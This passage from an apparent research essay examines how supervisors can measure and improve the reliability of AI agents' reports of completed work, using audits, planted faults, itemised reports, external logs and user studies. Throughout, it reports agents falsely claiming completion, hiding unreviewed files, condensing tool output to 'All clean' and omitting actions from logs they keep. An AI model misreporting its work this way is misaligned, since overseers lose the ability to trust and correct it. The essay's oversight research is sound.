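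The experiments don't show that this always happens or does harm. Elwin and colleagues report that people who had learned from selective feedback performed no worse. *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions* (Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth, 2012) found that selective feedback made people say yes too rarely when half or more of the cases deserved a yes, but not when only a fifth did. Shortfalls are usually a minority of silent runs, so the bias may be weaker for supervisors than it was for people picking companies.

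In *Living and Learning* (2012), participants in a simulated recruitment task saw how applicants turned out only if they hired them. Those trying to hire well kept their mistaken beliefs about which applicants were suitable. Those whose task was to learn hired more applicants, so they saw a more representative sample and corrected their beliefs. A supervisor can do the equivalent by inspecting some silent runs that they have no particular reason to doubt.

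### Auditing silent runs at random

The supervisor first decides what counts as a shortfall and what share of silent runs to audit, and then lets a random number generator choose the runs. If they audit *n* of the agent's *N* silent runs and find *m* shortfalls, the estimated chance of a shortfall after silence is simply

*q* = *m*/*n*

If they also audit every flagged run and confirm *F* shortfalls, the estimated recall is

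*r* = *F* / (*F* + *N* × *m*/*n*)

In the example, *q* is 12/45, or 27%, and *r* is 60/(60 + 241), or 20%.

Only the second formula corrects for the share of runs audited. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains why. If the choice of whom to investigate depends only on the test result, the estimated share of negative results that are correct is unbiased. A supervisor who will keep giving the agent the same kind of work can therefore act on *q*, and needs recall only when the work is about to get harder or easier.

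Both formulas assume that the audited silent runs are typical of the rest. De Groot and colleagues point out that nobody can test such an assumption with the audit data alone, because the information that would refute it is in the unchecked cases. Suppose the supervisor audits 45 silent runs that look doubtful, and these have shortfalls twice as often as the average silent run. The supervisor would find 24 shortfalls, and the formula would underestimate recall, putting it at 11%. A supervisor who prefers short runs because they are quick to audit would probably overestimate it. Suspicious reports are still worth following up, but those audits have to stay out of the sample.

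Audits of silent runs must also be as thorough as audits of flagged ones. De Groot and colleagues discuss a study of a test for elbow fractures in which patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray, while those who tested negative got a phone call after seven to ten days. But 181 patients who tested negative had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these X-rays to correct the figures, the share of negative results that were right fell below the study's 97% target. A supervisor would make the same mistake by opening the files named in a flag but only asking the agent a follow-up question about a silent run.

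Finding 12 shortfalls in a sample of 45 runs is compatible with a true *q* of about 15% to 42%, which puts recall between 14% and 31%. This estimate is rough, but it is precise enough to show that the agent's silence is weak evidence.

The same sample tells the supervisor much less about a good agent. An agent with 95% recall would leave 15 shortfalls among 680 silent runs. A 5% sample would be 34 runs, and nearly half the time it would contain none of the 15. The supervisor would then estimate recall at 100%. One shortfall in the sample would give an estimate of 93%, and two would give 88%.

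Cronin and Vickers found that medical studies have this weakness whenever they detect few of the missed cases. In their scan example, finding one cancer instead of two among the 40 people with normal scans raises the corrected sensitivity from 77% to 87%. They also describe a study of a swab test for cervical cancer that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single missed case among the patients investigated would have lowered it to 70%.

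### How many clean audits are enough?

If the supervisor audits *n* silent runs and finds no shortfall, the estimate of *q* is zero, which is not credible. A more useful figure is the highest rate that is still plausibly consistent with a clean sample. The probability that all *n* audited runs are sound is (1 − *q*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *q* is 3/*n* and lower when *q* is higher. Statisticians therefore call 3/*n* the approximate upper limit with 95% confidence.

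This is the "rule of three". Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, applies it to proofreading. Someone who has read 20 pages without finding a typo can conclude only that fewer than 15% of pages have one. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule for samples of more than 30 and urge surgeons to remember it when a report gives a complication rate of zero.

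A supervisor who can tolerate a 5% chance of a shortfall after silence therefore needs about 60 clean audits. For a limit of 1% they need about 300, and for 0.1% about 3,000. If one of the 300 audited runs has a shortfall, the upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

Even a fairly good agent will often fail to produce 300 clean audits. If 0.5% of its silent runs have a shortfall, the chance that all 300 audits are clean is only 22%. If 0.1% do, the chance is 74%.

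A supervisor needs far fewer audits to discover that an agent's silence is nearly worthless as evidence. About 26.5% of silent runs by the agent with 20% recall have a shortfall, so auditing ten of them at random will find at least one shortfall 95% of the time. A supervisor who has never audited a silent run could do this in a few days, and it would settle the question for many of the agents in OverclaimBench, at least on that kind of work.

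Whether 300 audits are worth the money depends on how much similar work will follow. At the earlier figure of $100 each, they cost $30,000. Suppose *q* is really 0.1% and an audit could avert a $10,000 loss, as before. Auditing a silent run then averts an expected loss of only $10, so the supervisor overspends by $90 on each of the 300. Afterwards they save $90 on each silent run they accept without an audit, so they break even after 300 more. A team that gives the agent thousands of similar jobs gains a lot from the initial audits, but one with a few dozen should probably go on auditing whatever matters.

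### Planted faults

Random audits are slow because most runs are sound. If 2% of runs have a shortfall and the agent flags half of them, an auditor has to open about 100 silent runs to find one shortfall. A supervisor can instead create shortfalls on purpose and check whether the agent flags them.

A supervisor can test the agent by removing a file or breaking a tool in a copy of a real job and counting how often the agent flags the shortfall. Because every run has a known shortfall, this measures recall directly, as it did for Guo and colleagues. A manager can also test the supervisors by adding silent reports on defective work to their usual queue. The share of these defects they miss is *s* in the break-even formula.

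Airports have used the second kind of test for decades. A system called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect something. If the image was planted, the system tells them so, and they examine the same bag again without it. A message also appears when a screener has missed a planted image (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*).

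That message gives screeners feedback they don't get from ordinary work, because real bombs are so rare that a screener could spend a career without learning whether they would notice one. The planted images also mean that screeners see threats more often, which matters because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the scores reflect how well screeners find real prohibited items. It compared the results of 1.2 million planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, with those of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners who found more of the planted images were also more likely to find the real items. The odds of passing a covert test were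 nearly 50% higher for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score.

But the screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than they found of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who detects 90% of planted images to detect 90% of real threats. They cite an earlier study in which screeners judged about a third of the planted images unrealistic. Scores also rose over the four years, perhaps because the screeners improved and perhaps because they had seen the same images before. The difference in detection rates might also reflect how well the testers hid the real items.

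Planted faults for AI agents are likely to have the same weakness, and it could be worse. The easiest faults to plant are broken tools and missing files, which leave a more visible trace than a file the agent skipped. An agent could therefore flag nearly every planted fault even if its silence about real work were weak evidence of success. A supervisor can reduce the problem by planting copies of shortfalls found in random audits, and by comparing the share of planted faults the agent reports with the share it reports of the shortfalls those audits find.

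Planted faults can also create a false sense of safety. According to Buser and colleagues, screeners who see threats only as planted images may assume a bag is harmless once the system tells them it contains no planted image, so they recommend frequent covert tests with real items. A supervisor who has just found the planted defect in a batch of reports might likewise relax about the rest.

Rating individual supervisors takes many planted faults. Buser and colleagues found that a screener had to see roughly 100 planted images before 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners, and more when most screeners scored highly. A team that plants one fault a week for each supervisor would need about two years to reach 100 each. It could estimate its overall miss rate sooner by pooling everyone's results, since 100 planted faults across the whole team give that rate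 to within about ten percentage points.

### Auditors' mistakes and outdated estimates

Auditors also miss shortfalls, especially in silent runs, where they have no flag to guide them. Agents therefore look more candid than they are. The programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues tested noticed fewer than half of the silent defects. If the auditor in the example finds every flagged shortfall but only half of the silent ones, they will find six silent shortfalls instead of 12 and estimate recall at 33% instead of 20%. If an auditor who misses half of the silent shortfalls finds none in 300 silent runs, the limit on *q* is 2%, not 1%.

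To estimate what share of defects the auditors miss, a supervisor can plant known defects in some of the runs they audit. If the auditors catch 60% of the planted defects, dividing the number of real silent shortfalls they find by 0.6 gives a better estimate of the total. This estimate will still be too low if the planted defects are easier to find than the real ones.

The estimates also apply only to the kind of work the supervisor sampled, because recall varies so much between tasks. Someone who uses an agent for security reviews, data analysis and customer letters needs a separate sample for each. Establishing a limit of 1% for each of the three takes about 900 clean audits in total.

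An update to the agent's model can make these figures obsolete. If an agent delivers 100 silent reports a week and the supervisor audits 5% of them, 300 audits take 60 weeks, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then. Auditing every silent report from the start would cut that to three weeks. Teams that use the same agent for the same kind of task could also combine their audits if they agree on what counts as a shortfall.

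A supervisor can run the same set of planted faults before and after an update. If the agent flags fewer of them after the update, its earlier record no longer justifies accepting silent reports unaudited. If it flags more, the developer may only have trained it to report that kind of fault, as OpenAI seems to have done with impossible tasks. The supervisor therefore still needs a new random sample before cutting back on audits.

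## Would a different kind of report solve the problem?

Audits can measure how reliably an agent's silence indicates success, but they don't make it more reliable. Developers could instead change the report so that missing work no longer looks like finished work.

### Itemised reports

The simplest proposal is a list of everything the supervisor asked for, with "done" or "not done" beside each item. For the billing service, the list would have 100 lines, 59 of them marked "not opened". A similar change worked for headlines, where stamping some "TRUE" made people much less likely to assume that fact-checkers had verified the unstamped ones.

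Each item in such a list needs a record that the supervisor can check, because asking the agent for the list isn't enough. The prompts in OverclaimBench asked agents how they had scoped their review, and most agents still hid the gap. Yang and colleagues propose that a claim of success specify the version of the work it concerns, the test conditions, the supporting record and whatever remains unchecked.

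In one of their cases, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it with a stand-in for the program it was meant to run in. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. But it hung on the user's next attempt. A report in the proposed form would give the test result and add that nobody had yet tried the plugin in the real program. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether such reports change what readers do.

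Showing the record helps only readers who understand it. Another agent ran a code-checking tool, cut its output down to "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied" and reported "All clean". The output it kept shows only that the check ran, and a later check found a formatting error. A supervisor who didn't know the tool might have read that output as confirmation that the code was clean.

Items that claim success need checking most. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with the records of their work. Nine reports conflicted with the records, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with the records. So a supervisor can mostly believe an agent that reports "not done", although a sample of 21 can't rule out an error rate of up to about 13%.

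A false item can also be more reassuring than a bare "done". *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 tasks that one agent had failed. The agent wrote a final report for 35 of them and each time claimed to have verified every requirement, so a checklist would have had every item ticked. In three cases it had noticed a discrepancy but blamed something else, such as a fault in its own test.

### Who keeps the record?

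If the agent also keeps the log, it can leave the same things out of both its report and the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves a simple version of this. Suppose a company requires a person to approve every email its agent sends. In one possible month, the agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In another, it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it. The two logs are identical, so nobody who reads only the log can tell whether the agent followed the rule.

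Cryptographic signatures don't help, because they protect the entries in a log but can't reveal an entry that the agent never wrote. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. When the software running the agent kept the log, linking its entries cryptographically exposed none of the 28, but a log kept outside that software exposed them all. Zhao therefore recommends a second record from something the agent doesn't control, such as the mail server that every email must pass through.

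A second record is easy to get for a file review. Smyth and colleagues measured coverage from the text that the agent's tools returned, and a program could use that text to attach a list of unopened files to every report. The list would have exposed the gap in all 622 silent reports on incomplete reviews. If the supervisor doesn't trust the agent's own software, the computer that stores the files could keep the list. But the list couldn't show whether the agent had read a file properly or recognised a defect in it.

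### Matching claims to evidence automatically

A complete record of a long task is too much to read, so several groups are building software that finds the evidence for each claim. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that reads an agent's transcript and draws a map linking the agent's claims to the actions, files and tests behind them. In one example, an agent added a function to a software library and reported a passing test run. The map showed that an earlier run had tested the function's main behaviour and a later one had tested an error case the agent thought of afterwards. A reviewer could see both that the tests had passed and how much they covered.

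A language model draws most of the map and can link a claim to the wrong evidence, so Kim and colleagues keep the original records available. They demonstrated the program on two tasks but didn't test whether it helps reviewers find errors.

Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, measured how well a model can match claims to evidence. They used 2,335 claims from fact-checking collections, not an agent's claims about its own work. The system sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims that lacked clear support, but also 295 of the 900 that had it. Of the 770 claims it let through, 165 (21%) lacked clear support, compared with 61% of all claims before matching. A reader still has to decide how much to trust a claim that the system didn't send back.

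### Do people find more errors when they can see the record?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* describes three Microsoft Research studies of how people check an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

The first used the agent's ordinary record, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. Participants ran three tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 attempts they completed gave a wrong result. One participant ordered a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant believed the log, according to which the agent had added three items to the cart, but the browser showed only two. In another task, the agent couldn't find an aquarium's youth price and used an estimate in six attempts. Only three of the six participants noticed.

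The second study compared three summaries of finished work: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of requirements with a list of the assumptions the agent had made. The third most resembled an itemised report. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants gave the right verdict 65% of the time with the checklist, 52% with the text and 39% with the flowchart. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little except the process.

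One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find. But people took about 525 seconds per task with it, compared with about 390 for either of the other designs. The researchers also used different tasks for each design, so the checklist tasks may have been easier.

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full record and linked each requirement to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the published averages.

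| | Ordinary record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The researchers report these differences as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results. They treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. People found errors faster (*g* = −0.65), but their overall accuracy barely changed (*g* = 0.18). All of the gain in accuracy came from two right answers that people had wrongly rejected when using the ordinary record. When people missed an error, they were much more confident with the new interface (*g* = 0.85).

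With so few participants, even the gain in speed is uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12. The increase in confidence is more worrying. The researchers suspect it came from the green check marks, which appeared beside every requirement that the agent's record showed as met, even if the record was wrong. One participant said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

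Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) got a similar result with a different design in *HANSEL*. Their program picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and opens them as the agent saw them, with filters in place and the evidence highlighted. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half with this program and half with ordinary source links. When they reached the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with the program and 168 without it.

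When the agent's answer was wrong, participants corrected it in 67.9% of cases with the program and 60.7% without. That is a difference of two cases out of 28, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 4.82 out of 7 without the program to 6.05 with it. The program might help more when the agent has done no research at all, because the program would then show no pages, but the user study didn't include such a case.

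In both experiments, people became faster and more confident but hardly better at catching errors. The speed is still useful, because at the rates Zhang and colleagues measured, a supervisor could check about 29% more answers in the same time, provided they didn't choose to check fewer because they felt more confident.

### Standing disclaimers

A much simpler idea is to print the same warning on every report, such as "this review may be incomplete". Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short texts about finance, medicine and AI. Some texts had no disclaimer, and the others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. Trust averaged 3.94 out of 5, and Todkar concludes that disclaimers did little to reduce it. Some participants took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty, which made them more confident in the text.

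This was a small exploratory survey, and one of its main measures is doubtful. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer and 3.40 when it was in bold, so many of them evidently weren't rating the effect of anything they had read.

A better reason to expect little from a standing disclaimer is that it appears on every report, so it can't help a supervisor tell successful runs from failed ones. At best it reminds the supervisor that the agent sometimes fails.

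### Signals whose absence counts as failure

A working alarm with nothing to report is silent, and so is a broken one. Engineers can tell the two apart by having a device send a regular signal while it works and treating a missing signal as a failure. On the *Royal Majesty*, an alarm that went off whenever the GPS receiver stopped confirming a satellite position would have sounded within an hour of departure.

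*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) suggests why a visible absence is safer. In the experiment, people diagnosed problems in a simulated process control system. Two groups had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials. Then one group lost the aid, and the other got wrong advice from it. A third group never had an aid.

Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When the aid disappeared, people mainly took longer, presumably because they could see that they had to do the diagnosis themselves. A false claim of completion is like the wrong advice. A report that omits a gap resembles neither failure, because it looks as if the aid had nothing to report. A status signal would make that gap obvious, like the aid's disappearance.

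For the billing service, the agent's software could issue a receipt for each file the agent opened and mark the review as incomplete until it had issued 100 receipts. A program can count the receipts, so the supervisor wouldn't have to notice that 59 were missing.

But treating every missing signal as a failure would cause false alarms. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tested agents that act in a simulated environment and must report when they have finished. An agent running InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 runs but never reported this in 201 of them. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents control robots and should end with a claim of success or failure, but 69 runs ended without one because they had reached a budget limit. It is safer to treat a missing report as "unknown" and check the work, although some checks will be unnecessary.

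A signal can also be present but wrong. The agents in *CodeActionBench* claimed success in 15% to 34% of their failed attempts. Signals about single steps also don't show whether the whole task succeeded, because an agent can carry out every step correctly and still not achieve what the user wanted. *RUIBench* (2026), another test of agents that control robots, added automatic checks of whether the robot had grasped or placed an object. Reporting failed actions lowered the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of completion from 87.5% to 81.2%.

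### Checking the result instead

The agents in *RUIBench* had often received evidence that they had failed. When a separate model looked at only the last images an agent had received, it recognised 70% of the false completion claims by Claude Code and 81% of those by OpenAI's Codex. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes going further and ignoring the agent's own judgement about whether it has finished. A check that the agent can't alter would decide instead, so the agent's silence wouldn't affect the result.

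The earlier formula still applies, but with the check's error rates in place of the agent's. If 30% of runs fall short, and a check catches 95% of those and wrongly rejects 2% of sound runs, then a run that passes has a 2.1% chance of a shortfall, even if the agent never flags anything. Someone still has to measure how often the check passes bad work, as *Bounded Loops* acknowledges. But this is easier than measuring how reliably an agent reports its own shortfalls, because a developer can usually run the same check on as many planted faults as they like.

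Some checks test the wrong thing. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examined the programs that decide whether simulated robots have completed their tasks. Some counted a task as complete when the robot only passed through the right position, and others counted it as failed when the robot had finished in a way the programmers hadn't foreseen.

In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000. It told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings, but the page still requested only 100 results. Finding the problem would have required testing what the user saw, because a test of the new default would have passed.

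A result can also be right when the report is wrong. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a test in which agents delivered 122 correct verdicts, but 16 responses misreported facts. This matters when another person or agent continues the work and relies on the report for what has happened so far. A passed check can also make people less careful, and may have done so for the programmers who confidently handed in code with silent defects.

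Much delegated work has no such test. A program can confirm that an agent opened every file of the billing service and found the known flaws, but it can't confirm that there are no others. A successful repair doesn't prove that the agent explained the fault correctly. Some rules depend on meaning, such as Zhao's example of a rule against disclosing identifying information. And a software team may not know whether a plan for its next round of work is good until it has followed the plan.

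Sometimes the user hasn't decided what would count as success. In the first Microsoft study, participants changed their requirements as they saw what was available. One noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and decided that five were probably enough. The task involving an aquarium pass didn't specify the day of the visit or whether the family lived in the state, and the savings depended on both.

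A supervisor can still test part of the work. For the security review, software can check which files the agent opened, and people can spend their time checking whether it understood them. They would need random audits, though, to learn how often the agent didn't understand the files it opened.
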